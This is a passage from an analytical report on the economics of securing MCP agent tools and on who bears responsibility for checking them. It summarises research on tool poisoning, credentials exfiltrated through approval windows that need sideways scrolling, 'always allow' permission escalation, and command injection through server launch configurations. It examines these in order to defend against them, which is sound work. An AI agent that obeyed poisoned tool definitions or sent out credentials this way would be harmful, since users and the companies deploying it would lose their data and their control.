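A company that reviews its lock files every month spends staff time on the work. If it skips the reviews and an attacker gets in, its customers may suffer much of the loss. Economists call such a loss an externality, meaning a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the decision-maker. A sensible company may put off a measure that would save more than it costs, because most of the saving would go to other people.

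### Carelessness at someone else's expense

*Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) compares how countries handled disputed withdrawals from cash machines. In the United States, the bank had to show that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. US banks had much less fraud even though they spent less on security. The countries' banking systems also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of liability. *The Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Moore, 2006) explains the British case as moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else bears the consequences. Bank staff knew that nobody would take customers' complaints seriously.

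Anderson also cites the economist Hal Varian's observation that a computer user might happily spend $100 on antivirus software to protect their own machine, but would hardly spend $1 to stop attackers from using that machine against Amazon or Microsoft. A company that leaves a long-lived key exposed is in a similar position if the thief uses the key against somebody else. The exposed key at Fireworks, for example, contributed to the attack on Cursor's users.

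The value of one person's care can also depend on what others do. Anderson and Moore illustrate this with a medieval city. If each family guards one stretch of the wall, the city's safety depends on the laziest family, whereas if a duel between champions decides the outcome, it depends on the best fighter.

An agent connected to several servers is like the city wall, because a poisoned definition from one server can affect how the model uses the others. Suppose each server has a 98 per cent chance (an invented figure) of containing no poisoned definitions. The chance that all of them are clean is about 90 per cent with five servers and 67 per cent with twenty. A careful author's work is therefore worth less to a user who also installs servers from careless authors.

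Finding a malicious release is more like the duel, since one skilled investigator can warn everyone, which gives others a reason to leave the search to someone else. A company that ignores releases less than three days old, as PyPI recommends, relies partly on other people to install or inspect them first. That is sensible for each company, but the delay would achieve much less if nobody examined new releases during those three days.

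### When a measure is worth adopting

A simple rule captures the effect of divided losses. A decider adopts a measure when

*s* × *p* × *r* × *L* > *c*

Here *c* is the yearly cost of the measure, *p* is the yearly chance of a loss without it, *r* is the share of that risk the measure removes, *L* is the total loss to everyone, and *s* is the share of the loss that the decider bears.

In this invented example, a company has a 2 per cent chance each year of an attack that would cost everyone involved $2 million in total. A security measure would halve that risk and cost $8,000 a year, or 80 hours of an engineer's time at $100 an hour. The total expected benefit is 0.02 × 0.5 × $2,000,000 = $20,000 a year, so everyone involved would together be $12,000 a year better off. But if the company bears only 30 per cent of the loss from an attack, its own expected benefit is $6,000 a year. It would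 lose $2,000 a year by adopting the measure, so it declines.

The company would change its mind if its share of the loss rose above 40 per cent, or if the cost fell below $6,000, for instance because a language model took over some of the reviewing.

The rule treats a 2 per cent chance of losing $2 million as equivalent to a certain loss of $40,000. A cautious company might pay more than that to avoid the risk, while a very small one might pay less because it can't lose more than it owns. A company with only $200,000 can bear at most 10 per cent of a $2 million loss, even if it is legally liable for all of it.

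### How much to spend

Some security spending is a matter of degree, such as the number of hours spent on reviews. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, calculate the best amount for a firm that bears the whole loss. In their model, *t* is the chance that someone attacks a set of information, *v* is the chance that the attack succeeds without further spending, and *λ* is the resulting loss. Spending an amount *z* lowers the chance of success from *v* to *S*(*z*, *v*). The firm's expected net benefit is:

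[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)] × *t* × *λ* − *z*

The adoption rule is a yes-or-no version of this formula with the decider's share added. Here *p* is *v* × *t*, *L* is *λ*, and *r* is the proportion by which spending reduces *v*. In the model, the firm should keep spending until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss.

The model assumes that information nobody can breach stays safe without spending, and that spending nothing leaves the risk unchanged. Each extra dollar is assumed to reduce the risk, but by less than the dollar before it, and enough spending brings the risk as close to zero as the firm likes. The model also assumes that there is one kind of attack and one period, the loss isn't catastrophic, the firm cares only about average outcomes, and new security has no fixed cost.

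Gordon and Loeb tried two families of formulas for how spending reduces risk. In both, the best amount to spend never exceeded 1/*e*, or about 37 per cent, of the expected loss. This became known as the 37 per cent rule, but it doesn't always hold. In *On the Gordon & Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (2006), Willemson constructed formulas that meet the original assumptions and justify spending up to 50 per cent. By relaxing one technical condition, he got arbitrarily close to 100 per cent. According to *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), mathematicians have since extended the 37 per cent result to a large range of formulas, though it fails outside their conditions. Willemson also points out that there is no reason to assume either original family describes a real security problem.

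The model is more useful for showing what happens when a firm bears only part of the loss. In the simplest version of the first family, *S* = *v* / (*αz* + 1), where *α* measures how effective the spending is. Adding the firm's share *s* gives the best amount as:

*z*\* = (√(*α* × *s* × *v* × *t* × *λ*) − 1) / *α*

If *α* = 0.00001, *v* = 0.5 and *t* × *λ* = $400,000, which are close to the values in one of Gordon and Loeb's illustrations, the expected loss is $200,000. A firm that bears all of it should spend $41,421, or about 21 per cent. A firm that bears half the loss or less should spend nothing, because even the first dollar would save it no more than a dollar. A firm that bears 30 per cent of the loss therefore spends nothing, rather than 30 per cent of $41,421.

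Gordon and Loeb's assumption of no fixed cost fits agent tools poorly. A login doesn't reduce risk until it is fully set up, so the operator has to pay for the whole set-up before getting any protection. Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that a large enough fixed cost would rule out any investment.

Their second family of formulas gives another reason not to spend. With the same *α* and *t* × *λ*, spending is worthwhile only when *v* is between about 0.1 and 0.7. Above that range, the information is so exposed that a little extra security hardly helps. A machine with dozens of unreviewed servers could be in this position, since pinning one would leave an attacker plenty of other ways in.

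### Five deciders and one loss

Suppose the $2 million loss comes from a third-party mail server that one company has connected to its agents. The table divides the loss among five parties and gives each party's share of the measure's $20,000 yearly benefit. All the figures are invented.

| Decider | Share of the loss | Yearly benefit | Main form of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool author | 1% | $200 | Damaged reputation |
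| Registry | 1% | $200 | Complaints and clean-up work |
| Host maker | 8% | $1,600 | Support requests and lost subscriptions |
| Deploying company | 30% | $6,000 | Investigation, new keys and lost business |
| Customers | 60% | $12,000 | Exposed data and fraud |

Only the customers, taken together, would gain more than the $8,000 cost, but they can't install anything on the company's machines and may not even know that it uses agents. If there are 10,000 of them, each would gain $1.20 a year, which is too little to make anyone complain.

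The tool author has the least reason to act, because a volunteer would spend evenings worth $8,000 to save $200. The deploying company is in a better position because it controls its own installation and bears a substantial share of the loss, but in this example it still doesn't have enough reason to act.

Host makers and registries can spread the cost over many users. Suppose a host maker could build and maintain pinning of tool definitions for $40,000 a year, and 1,000 companies would each get the same $20,000 benefit. The host maker's 8 per cent share of the $20 million total would be $1.6 million. On these figures it should adopt pinning at once, yet Ameur and colleagues found that none of the eight products they surveyed requested approval again after a tool's inputs had widened.

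One possible explanation is that the host maker's real cost is much higher than $40,000 because repeated approval requests annoy users and drive some of them to a competitor. Anderson argues that software platforms grow by attracting developers, and that compulsory security makes their work harder. Releasing a product early and fixing it later can therefore be rational. Anderson and Moore add that vendors often neglect security while building their market position, then add too much of it later to lock customers in. The early design of MCP, with its optional login and easy-to-build servers, fits the first half of this pattern, though that doesn't prove what its designers intended.

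The host maker's share may also be far below 8 per cent. If the victim never learns that the attacker got in through an agent tool, nobody will cancel a subscription because of it.

A registry can protect many people with one check. But a free public registry doesn't earn more by preventing losses, and if it makes publishing harder, some authors may list their servers elsewhere.

### Quality that buyers cannot see

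A careful author could recover the cost if users preferred careful servers. For that to happen, users have to be able to recognise them.

Anderson explains the difficulty with the economist George Akerlof's example of a used-car market. In it, 100 good cars are worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, or lemons, are worth $1,000 each, but only the sellers know which is which. Buyers start by offering the average value, $2,000. The owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only lemons are left. Once buyers notice this, the price falls to $1,000.

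The same thing can happen with agent tools. Suppose companies would pay $10 a month more for a carefully maintained server, and half of all servers are carefully maintained. A company that can't tell them apart would pay at most $5 extra for any of them. If careful maintenance costs $7 a month per customer, a careful author loses $2, while a careless one keeps the $5. The careful author has a reason to cut back on maintenance or leave. These numbers are invented too. Most MCP servers are free, so their authors compete for users and reputation more than for money. Many volunteers also take care because they use the tool themselves or are proud of it, so careful servers are unlikely to disappear.

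Anderson and Moore point out that software vendors often don't know how secure their products are either. *Same Name, Different Server* found that GitHub stars are a poor sign of safety. Buyers may also resist paying for security. Bucknall and colleagues note that people who treat the price of an insecure product as normal may refuse to pay extra for a secure one, even if they would have paid the higher price had there been no alternative.

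A buyer can check within seconds whether a server requires a login by sending it a request without a token, but will find it much harder to check whether the author reviews dependencies every month or protects the credentials used for publishing. Authors who want to attract users therefore have more reason to add a login than to maintain it well. Zhou and colleagues found flaws in all 119 logins they tested, which is consistent with this, although the difficulty of the login rules could explain the flaws equally well.

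A certificate from an independent evaluator could make hidden quality visible, but it matters who pays the evaluator. Under the Orange Book, an early US standard for secure computers, the government evaluated the products it would rely on. Under later European and international schemes, the vendor paid a commercial laboratory. Anderson writes that vendors could then look for the most lenient laboratory, and that the newer approach had not been satisfactory in any of the half-dozen or so disputed cases he had worked on.

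Certificates can attract dishonest sellers. Anderson and Moore cite Benjamin Edelman's finding that about 3 per cent of websites were malicious, compared with about 8 per cent of those certified by one large vendor. Dubious companies had more to gain from buying a certificate. A safety badge for MCP servers could have the same problem unless the evaluator works for the users or loses something when a certified server turns out to be malicious.

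### When ignoring the advice is sensible

The argument about divided losses depends on the measure being worthwhile for people as a whole, and it may not be. In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, Herley (2009) argues that users who ignore security advice are often right to do so, because following it would burden them more than the attacks do.

Everyone has to follow security advice all the time, while an attack harms only a few people. Herley gives the example of an attack that affects 1 per cent of users a year, with each victim losing ten hours. Spread over all users, that is six minutes a year, or just under one second a day. Any advice that takes each user longer than that to follow uses more time than it saves, even if it prevents every such attack.

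He applies the same reasoning to phishing, in which criminals use fake websites to steal passwords. He puts US phishing losses at $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each of 180 million adults online. At the minimum wage of the time, 33 cents was about 2.6 minutes' pay. Learning to recognise a fake web address takes much longer, and attackers keep inventing new ones. He also found no evidence that a browser's warning about a site's security certificate had ever saved a user from harm. Almost all of these warnings were about legitimate sites with outdated or badly configured certificates.

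Herley's complaint is that security experts treat users' time as free, not that the advice has no benefit. One official US list had 51 tips, each leading to at least a page of text. A single tip might be worth following, but nobody has time for all of them. Experts also tend to describe the worst case, while users respond to what usually happens. If one person in 270 falls victim to phishing each year, as Herley's figures imply, the harm to a victim is 270 times the average harm per user.

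His test is whether the harm avoided exceeds the cost. In the notation of the adoption rule, this is *p* × *r* × *L* > *c*, without *s*. If a measure fails the test, putting it off is right for everyone, and making the decider bear more of the loss would only force people to waste money.

An employee who approves every request from an agent tool without reading it may have judged the risk quite well. Few large losses have been confirmed, and users can receive a great many approval requests. Suppose a company's 1,000 employees each get one request a week and spend two minutes on it. At $50 an hour, that costs the company about $87,000 a year. If the yearly chance of an attack is 1 per cent and the requests halve it, they are worthwhile only if an attack would cost more than about $17 million.

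But much of that cost comes from asking every employee separately. One person reviewing the changes for the whole company might spend 40 hours a year on 30 servers, the estimate used earlier for pinned definitions. At the same hourly rate, this would cost $2,000, and the measure would be worthwhile for any loss above $400,000. So Herley's argument is strongest against measures that interrupt everybody, and much weaker against a lock file or a narrow key that most employees never notice.

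Counting past victims can also understate a measure's benefit. Herley himself notes that phishing sites rarely used certificates because attackers preferred having none to risking a warning. The warnings may therefore have deterred one method of attack even if they never saved a user directly. Similarly, if most hosts checked for changed definitions, attackers might stop changing them, and the checks would then appear to catch nothing.

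A short record of losses is also a poor guide to risk when a few rare disasters cause most of the damage. A hundred companies could go several years without a serious loss and still face an average risk high enough to justify the cost of a security measure.

### Data that would decide between the two accounts

Nobody has published the figures needed to settle this disagreement for agent tools. Researchers would need to know how often companies with and without a given measure are attacked, how much each attack costs everyone affected, and how many hours the measure takes. If the hours cost more than the losses avoided, Herley's account is right for that measure. If the losses avoided are larger and companies still decline to adopt it, divided losses are the better explanation, particularly if the companies that bear the smallest share of the losses decline most often.

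To detect a fall in the yearly risk from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, researchers would need to follow about 2,300 companies with the measure and 2,300 without it for a year, at the usual 5 per cent significance level and with the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. The two groups would have to be otherwise similar, because companies that adopt a measure probably also have better security in other ways. A host maker could run a fairer test by switching on a new check for randomly chosen customers first and comparing their incidents with everyone else's.

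Loss figures would also have to include the losses of customers and other companies. If researchers counted only the deploying company's losses, they would miss most of the damage in the invented example and might wrongly conclude that the measure wasn't worth its cost.

### Liability, insurance and purchasing terms

Liability law can make the company that decides on a measure bear more of the loss. If customers could recover half of their losses from the deploying company, its share in the example would rise from 30 to 60 per cent. The measure would then save the company $12,000 a year, so the company would adopt it. Anderson and Moore cite the long-standing legal principle that liability should fall on whoever can best manage the risk. US banking rules come close to this. Herley explains that customers who report an unauthorised transfer within two days of discovering it can lose at most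 $50, even if they wrote their PIN on the card. This gives the bank a strong reason to prevent fraud, though it leaves customers with little reason to follow security advice.

For agent tools, it is harder to say who can best manage the risk, because the tool's author can fix the code, the maker of the host application can check tool definitions, and the company deploying the tool can limit its credentials. Making a volunteer author liable for $2 million would probably lead them to stop publishing, and the victims would still not get their money.

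Insurance on its own weakens the company's incentive to adopt the measure, because it reduces the company's share of the loss. If a policy pays $500,000 of the company's $600,000 share in the example, the measure saves the company only $1,000 a year and the insurer $5,000. The insurer can restore the incentive by lowering premiums for policyholders who adopt the measure. Massacci, Swierzbinski and Williams (2017), in *Cyberinsurance and Public Policy*, quote the US Department of Homeland Security's hope that insurers would base premiums on how well policyholders protect themselves. But even if the insurer passed on its whole saving, the company would gain only the original $6,000, which is less than the $8,000 the measure costs. Insurance can't make the company take account of its customers' losses unless the company is liable for them.

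The insurer also has to know whether the company keeps the measure in place, which is difficult if the measure is a monthly review. And one attack can hit many policyholders at once, which Anderson and Moore gave as one reason the cyber-insurance market was still small in 2006. An attack like the one on LiteLLM could produce many claims on the same day.

Purchasing terms give a seller a separate reason to act. If a large customer will only buy servers with a login and narrow permissions, a seller who doesn't provide them risks losing the sale. A seller who would save only $200 through fewer attacks may spend $8,000 on these measures to win a contract with a profit of $10,000. Bucknall and colleagues give the older example of the payment-card industry, which required encrypted web connections for financial transactions when most of the web did without them. They suggest that large companies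 and government agencies could similarly require certification for critical MCP servers. Purchasing terms work only where there is a sale. A company that downloads a free server has no contract in which to set terms, although it can refuse to use the server or pay someone to maintain it.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act turns some of these requirements into law. The Act has been in force since 10 December 2024, but companies don't have to meet all of its requirements until 11 December 2027, according to CMS's *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product*. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). These reports are due within 24 hours, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Severe incidents include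 the introduction of malicious code into a product, according to TechTarget, so a hijacked release of a commercial MCP server would probably qualify.

The Act covers software and hardware products sold in the EU, along with their remote data processing. It should therefore cover a local MCP server that a company sells and a remote server that is part of such a product. It is less clear whether the Act covers a hosted service sold on its own. The European Commission published guidance on the Act on 27 July 2026, but Jones Day notes that the guidance isn't binding.

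Products on the market before 11 December 2027 are generally exempt from the main rules unless their manufacturers substantially modify them after that date. The reporting duties apply to older products too, even ones the manufacturer no longer supports, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*.

The text of the Cyber Resilience Act on SpringLex (2024) exempts people who contribute code to open-source products that are not under their responsibility. Developers who publish their own code without trying to make money from it also have no duties, but this changes if they start selling the software or support for it, according to OpenSSF's *Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) Brief Guide for Open Source Software (OSS) Developers*. Accepting donations without intending to make a profit doesn't count as commercial activity, according to a passage quoted in GitHub's *What the EU's new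 software legislation means for developers* (2024).

The Act also creates a category of open-source stewards, for organisations that give lasting support to open-source software intended for commercial use. BCLP's *The Cyber Resilience Act’s obligations for open source software* describes the definition as broad enough to include the Linux Foundation, which now hosts MCP. Stewards' duties include having a documented cybersecurity policy, but unlike manufacturers they don't face administrative fines, according to heise online's *Cyber Resilience Act*.

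The Act gives companies that sell hosts and servers a new financial reason to secure them, but barely changes an unpaid author's incentives. This protects volunteers from penalties they couldn't afford. However, when a company installs a volunteer's free server for its own use, the Act may not require anyone to fix the server's security flaws.

The reporting duty could eventually supply some of the missing data. If the authorities published totals by type of product, researchers could begin to estimate how often attackers succeed against commercial agent tools. The count would be incomplete because manufacturers have to report the problems they know about but needn't search all their old products for others, according to Addleshaw Goddard. It would also leave out most free servers and the hours companies spend on prevention, so researchers would still need to collect those figures from the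 companies.

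## How responsibility passes from the protocol to the user

There may be no legal duty to fix a volunteer's free server, and MCP's documents don't make any one party responsible for checking that a tool is safe to run. Six parties can each do part of the checking: the protocol's maintainers, the developers of its software kits, the registry's operators, the host maker, the deploying company and the user who clicks "approve". Most of them leave much of it to the next party.

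### Requirements and recommendations in the protocol

The Model Context Protocol tools page requires servers to validate inputs, control access, limit how often callers can use a tool and clean up outputs. These rules guide honest developers, but a malicious developer can ignore them, and no step in the protocol tests whether a server complies.

A client could do some of that testing, but most of its duties are recommended rather than required. It should ask the user to confirm sensitive operations, show the user the inputs before sending them, check the results before the model reads them, and keep a log.

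The protocol requires a client to reject a tool over its definition in only one case. A server can mark certain inputs to be copied into the header of a web request, where network equipment can read them. If the marking breaks the formatting rules, a client that connects over the web must drop the tool. No rule requires the client to drop a tool whose description has changed since the user approved it, although a program can detect that automatically too.

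The maintainers word the user's duty much more strictly. In the November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol overview, they write, "Users must explicitly consent to and understand all data access and operations." Bucknall and colleagues quote the same words from the current version. A specification can't make a person understand what a database query will do in the way it can make a program send its messages in a set format.

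The July 2026 revision moved more of the security work to developers and platform operators, according to SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges*. For example, it removed sessions, so a server that has to remember a shopping basket between calls now gives the model an identifier for it, which the model includes in later calls. Anyone who guesses the identifier could open the basket unless the developer checks the caller's permission every time. The maintainers recommend this check on the tools page, but they label the passage as guidance, not part of the standard.

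Users have little say in how these duties are divided. Bucknall and colleagues write that two lead maintainers, appointed for life, have ultimate authority over MCP, and six core maintainers direct the technical work. A separate board controls the budget of the foundation that hosts the protocol. The foundation's eight top-tier members, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, each have a seat on the board. The next tier shares one seat, and the lower tiers have none. Outsiders can propose changes, but the maintainers decide whether a recommendation becomes a requirement.

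### The software kits and the OX Security dispute

Most developers use an official software kit instead of writing the protocol's messages themselves. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) found that 81.1 per cent of the open-source applications it examined used one. A safety check built into the kits could therefore reach about four in five of these applications, once their developers updated to the new version.

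The maintainers accept responsibility for some flaws in the kits, such as leaked tokens and ways around a login, and coordinate fixes across programming languages. But the Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* rules out protecting a host from a malicious local server. The host starts such a server by running a command, so the server's code is already running on the machine before the two exchange messages. The maintainers write that the kit's local connection "is not a sandbox". Anyone who wants to isolate the server has to arrange it separately.

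In April 2026, the security company OX Security argued that this way of launching servers was itself a vulnerability. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* calls it "an architectural design decision", not a traditional coding error. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, the researchers found it while examining GPT Researcher, an application that let users add a local MCP server by supplying the command to start it. The machine hosting the application would run any operating-system command a user supplied. If the command didn't start a real MCP server, the user saw an error message, but only after the command had run. The researchers first suspected an adapter from LangChain, which makes software for building agents, then traced the behaviour to MCP's official code.

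OX Security's researchers ran commands on six live services with paying customers, and their reports to developers led to ten public vulnerability records rated high or critical. *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* (Muncaster, 2026) also reports the company's estimate that up to 200,000 running copies could be vulnerable. The estimate doesn't show how many of those copies let a stranger supply the command. "Developers are not security engineers," the researchers argued, so it is unrealistic to expect tens of thousands of them to find and fix the same problem separately.

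Anthropic replied, "We do not consider this a valid security vulnerability", because a user has to approve the change to the configuration file. LangChain also called the behaviour expected. A sound technical argument supports this position. A kit that starts local programs has to run commands, and it can't distinguish the machine owner's commands from a stranger's, but the host's developer can. Anthropic later clarified the security policy, which treats the configuration as trusted and leaves safeguards to the host's developer.

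ARMO, another security company, accepts that OX's research is real but objects to singling out MCP. Files in a project folder can already make a code editor run a command when someone opens the folder, and a package can run a script when someone installs it. These comparisons show that the design is normal for developer tools, but not that it is safe.

One proposed fix was for clients to start only verified servers, each described in a file called a manifest, instead of running whatever command the configuration contained. Bucknall and colleagues point out that this would have broken the launch process for every existing local server. Each server author would have had to publish a manifest, and each client developer would have had to enforce the rule.

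Writing the manifests may be the easier part, since language models drafted AgentBound's permission lists cheaply. Servers that nobody maintains are a harder problem, because they would stop working. Some of their users would lose a tool they rely on, though losing a discontinued server with known vulnerabilities might be an improvement. The change would also break more servers as more people adopt MCP, so if the maintainers ever intend to make it, waiting will make it more disruptive.

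Much of the disagreement depends on who writes the configuration. On a personal laptop, the user supplies the command and could have run it anyway, so Anthropic's answer is convincing. In a web application like GPT Researcher, a stranger may supply a command that runs on someone else's machine, and the machine's owner never gets to approve it. The application's developer is then at fault for passing on untrusted text. But so many developers make this mistake that leaving each of them to avoid it isn't working well. The kits could offer a strict mode that runs only commands from a fixed list, which wouldn't affect existing servers. However, the developers who most need this mode would be the least likely to know they should switch it on.

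### What the registry screens

The official registry opened in September 2025 with little screening. In the launch announcement, Model Context Protocol (2025) invited users to report servers that contained malicious code or impersonated a legitimate service, so that maintainers could remove them. According to a maintainer quoted by Socket, the team was leaving source code problems to the package registries and putting off code scanning and defences against tool poisoning until later versions.

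The registry is still a preview, and its operators leave code scanning to package registries and to the marketplaces that copy the official listings. The Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* page mentions possible additions, including automated spam detection and a way for users to report problems, but no check for tool poisoning. Under *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy*, the operators remove malware, spam, illegal content and servers that don't work, but they keep servers with security vulnerabilities and warn users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation".

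A remote server can be listed in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) registry without a public package, so npm and PyPI have nothing to scan. When the registry's operators remove a malicious server, they normally mark its entry "deleted" but leave the data available, and each marketplace has to act on the label. To report a malicious server, a user has to contact the package registry and also open an issue on GitHub, according to the MCP questions page.

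Muncaster also reports that OX Security looked up 5,095 hostnames from three registries, including the official one, and found that more than 2 per cent no longer led to a server. Some were available to buy, and a buyer could impersonate the original server while the listing looked the same as before.

The operators verify that publishers own the names they use, but this check has had a flaw. A server's listing can point to a container image stored elsewhere. Before version 1.7.9 of the registry software, if the image's host returned a "too busy" response, the software skipped the ownership check and accepted the listing (NVD's *CVE-2026-45781 Detail*). A publisher could therefore attach their own server name to an image they didn't control.

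Marketplaces don't reliably fill the gaps in the protocol's security. In *Beyond the Protocol*, Song, Shen and colleagues (2025) submitted a test server to Smithery, MCP.so and Glama. Its weather tool called a hidden function whose name was one letter different from a legitimate one. All three marketplaces accepted the server, and Glama labelled it "safe to use". The hidden function did nothing harmful, so a scanner looking only for dangerous operations would have been right to find none. But the server's documentation described it as a simulation of malicious behaviour, so it seems nobody read the documentation or nobody acted on it.

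### What hosts and companies check

The host receives every tool definition before the model does, so it is a natural place to check them. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven hosts and found that five didn't examine definitions for suspicious content. Six of the hosts used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, yet the attacks had different results across hosts, so the host's design also affects safety.

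Majeed and colleagues searched GitHub until June 2026 for applications that connect to MCP servers, left out projects with fewer than ten stars, and had a language model classify the code of the remaining 1,723. In a sample of 30 applications, 96.5 per cent of the model's classifications agreed with manual ones.

| Control in the application | Share of applications |
|---|---|
| Logs at least some tool activity | 90.8% |
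| Lets the user enable or disable servers or tools | 77.2% |
| Stops before a tool call until the user approves it | 37.2% |
| Has neither an enable/disable control nor an approval step | 20.0% |

NextChat sends the model's request straight to the tool and records it in a log. ChatMCP opens a window that stays open until the user allows or cancels the call. Both designs are compatible with the protocol, because human approval is only a recommendation on the tools page.

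The 37.2 per cent figure gives a small project the same weight as a popular one and leaves out commercial products whose code isn't public, so it doesn't measure how many people have protection. Almost a third of the applications are developer tools or server-management components, where a person may not be present to approve anything.

A deploying company can restrict its employees' choice of MCP servers before they see a prompt. GitHub's *MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Stable in public preview* (2025) describes how an administrator can give VS Code a list of servers. A separate policy setting determines whether the editor enforces the list or only recommends it. A company that uploads a list but never changes that setting could wrongly believe the list is enforced.

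GitHub suggests that companies can host such a list by copying the official registry's open-source software. But the registry's maintainers write that they didn't design the software for this and can't support it, so a company that does so takes on another program to maintain. GitHub's other suggestion is a service that Microsoft manages.

### The user who clicks "approve"

If nobody else has examined a tool, the user has to decide whether to trust it. Song and colleagues tested how well users make that decision. They recruited 20 participants from universities, research institutes and the participants' own contacts. Most were researchers, developers or students, and 18 had some familiarity with MCP.

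Participants first chose servers for a travel-planning agent from a simulated marketplace. The researchers didn't tell them that four of the 13 servers were malicious. Fifteen participants (75 per cent) chose at least one of the four. Participants picked 3.15 servers on average, and someone who picked three at random would have a 71 per cent chance of including a malicious one. This suggests that participants weren't screening for safety at all, not that the malicious servers were especially tempting. One participant said they had concentrated on what the servers could do rather than safety.

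The researchers then revealed that four servers were malicious and asked participants to find them. Only one person found all four, and eight found none. The six participants who worked in security found 2.2 on average, compared with 0.7 for the other 14. These averages are rough because the sample was so small. Still, security expertise seems to have helped, and most users of agent tools don't have it.

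However, expertise doesn't guarantee attention. Nine participants (45 per cent) admitted in interviews that they stopped reading warnings and permission requests closely after the first few uses, and five habitually switched on automatic approval. The participant who had found all four malicious servers was among those who had stopped checking. This developer said that after the first couple of times it was easier to "just approve everything by default".

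Security researchers use the term "approval fatigue" for users' tendency to approve requests without reading them. Suppose an agent makes 40 tool calls in ten minutes and the user needs 15 seconds to read each request. Reading them all would take ten minutes, as long as the task. If all 40 are harmless, as they nearly always are, the user learns that reading them is a waste of time.

Careful reading may not be enough either. Huang and colleagues found that the approval windows in Claude Desktop and Cline included every input but made users scroll sideways to see long ones in full. In their test attack, the stolen credentials were in an extra field beyond the visible part of the window, so a user could read everything on the screen and still approve sending the credentials to the attacker.

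A single approval can also cover much more than the user had in mind. Muncaster describes a test in which OX Security connected a malicious server to Claude Code. The server requested a harmless file, and the user chose "always allow". It then requested a type of file that often holds passwords, and received it without another prompt. Anthropic responded that this is the documented behaviour, and that the model's ability to spot malicious content is not a security boundary. The test used Haiku 3.5, an old and small model, so a current one might have refused. But the user would still have been relying on the model's judgement, because the permission no longer offered protection.

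Neither Song and colleagues nor Majeed and colleagues measured how often people approve requests in everyday work. The first study, in 2025, relied on what 20 people said about their habits, and the second, in 2026, recorded which controls an application's code contained. Host makers could get much better figures from their own logs by measuring how many requests users refuse, how long they look at each one and how many users turn the requests off. A refusal rate close to zero wouldn't prove that users had stopped reading, since most requests are legitimate. Adding a few harmless test requests that a careful user should refuse would help show whether users were still reading.

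### When passing on the duty works

Leaving a decision to the user is sometimes reasonable. For example, an agent might ask a traveller to approve payment for a flight to New York. The traveller knows which flight they want, can see the price, is asked only once, and loses little by refusing. Nobody earlier in the chain could make this decision better, because neither the protocol's maintainers nor the airline knows whether the traveller wants to go.

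Passing on a duty works when the person who receives it has the knowledge and time to judge and the power to refuse. Checking whether a tool's description has changed is very different from approving a flight. The table shows whether that check meets the same conditions.

| Party | Knowledge | Time | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol maintainers | Don't see individual servers' changes | Can't review every server | Can require clients to check |
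| Software kits | Can process each definition a server sends | Comparison is automatic | Could withhold a tool, if the host's developer uses the feature |
| Registry operators | See the listing, not the full tool definitions | Limited | Can remove a listing, but not installed copies |
| Host maker | Can store the approved definition and compare it | Comparison is automatic; building it takes weeks | Can withhold the tool |
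| Deploying company | Needs a host or gateway that records definitions | One reviewer can serve all employees | Can block a server, if its hosts enforce the list |
| User | Often sees only a name and some inputs | Seconds per request | Can refuse, but the task may stop |

The host maker comes closest to meeting all three conditions for detecting a change. A person still has to judge whether the new wording is harmless, and a company reviewer can usually do that better than an employee in the middle of a task. But the protocol doesn't require the host to compare definitions, and a company can't review a change its software never reports. The user is then formally responsible for a change they have no practical way to notice. Nobody takes charge of the measure, even though everyone in the chain can point to someone else who should.

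The users in Song and colleagues' study didn't see themselves as responsible either. Sixteen of the 20 thought that marketplaces should act as gatekeepers, and at least 14 said that star ratings, verified icons and similar assurances made them trust a server more and worry less. The registry's operators rely on marketplaces to examine servers more closely, and users take a marketplace's badge as a sign that someone has done so. If the marketplace hasn't examined the server, the badge makes matters worse, because it leads users to skip their own check, which was the only one left.

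MCP's maintainers have begun work on part of the problem. Their Security Interest Group covers ways to verify a server's identity before a client uses it, according to the group's Model Context Protocol page. It reviews proposals and passes them to the teams that could add them to the standard. A reliable identity check could have shown that the unofficial Postmark server came from an outsider. It wouldn't detect a harmful change made by a server's real operator, so hosts would still need to compare tool definitions.

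## How organisations decide to wait

A company that deploys agents can provide some of its own protection instead of relying entirely on host makers. It can restrict its credentials, pin the software versions it uses and choose which servers its employees may access. Where these measures are missing, the company may never have decided to leave them out, because a tool can go into daily use without anyone having to ask whether it is safe.

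Direct evidence about motives is limited. Researchers have mostly asked companies which measures they use, not why they lack the others. The explanations here therefore rest partly on inference and partly on studies of related work, such as writing code with an AI assistant and signing software.

### From one developer's trial to daily use

Suppose a developer wants an agent to answer questions about customer orders. The developer copies a start command from a server's web page into the host's configuration file and tries the server on made-up data. It works, so two days later the developer swaps the test key for one that opens the real order database. The only key available has full access. Two colleagues copy the file, including the key. A month later, someone schedules the agent to write a nightly report, so the server now runs every day with company credentials, and its start command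 still fetches the newest release.

None of these steps necessarily triggers a security review. Many companies check software when they buy it, but this server is free, so there is no purchase order or supplier contract. Installing a program often requires an administrator's password, but the server runs with the developer's own privileges. Colleagues may review changes to the company's product, but a settings file on a laptop isn't part of the product.

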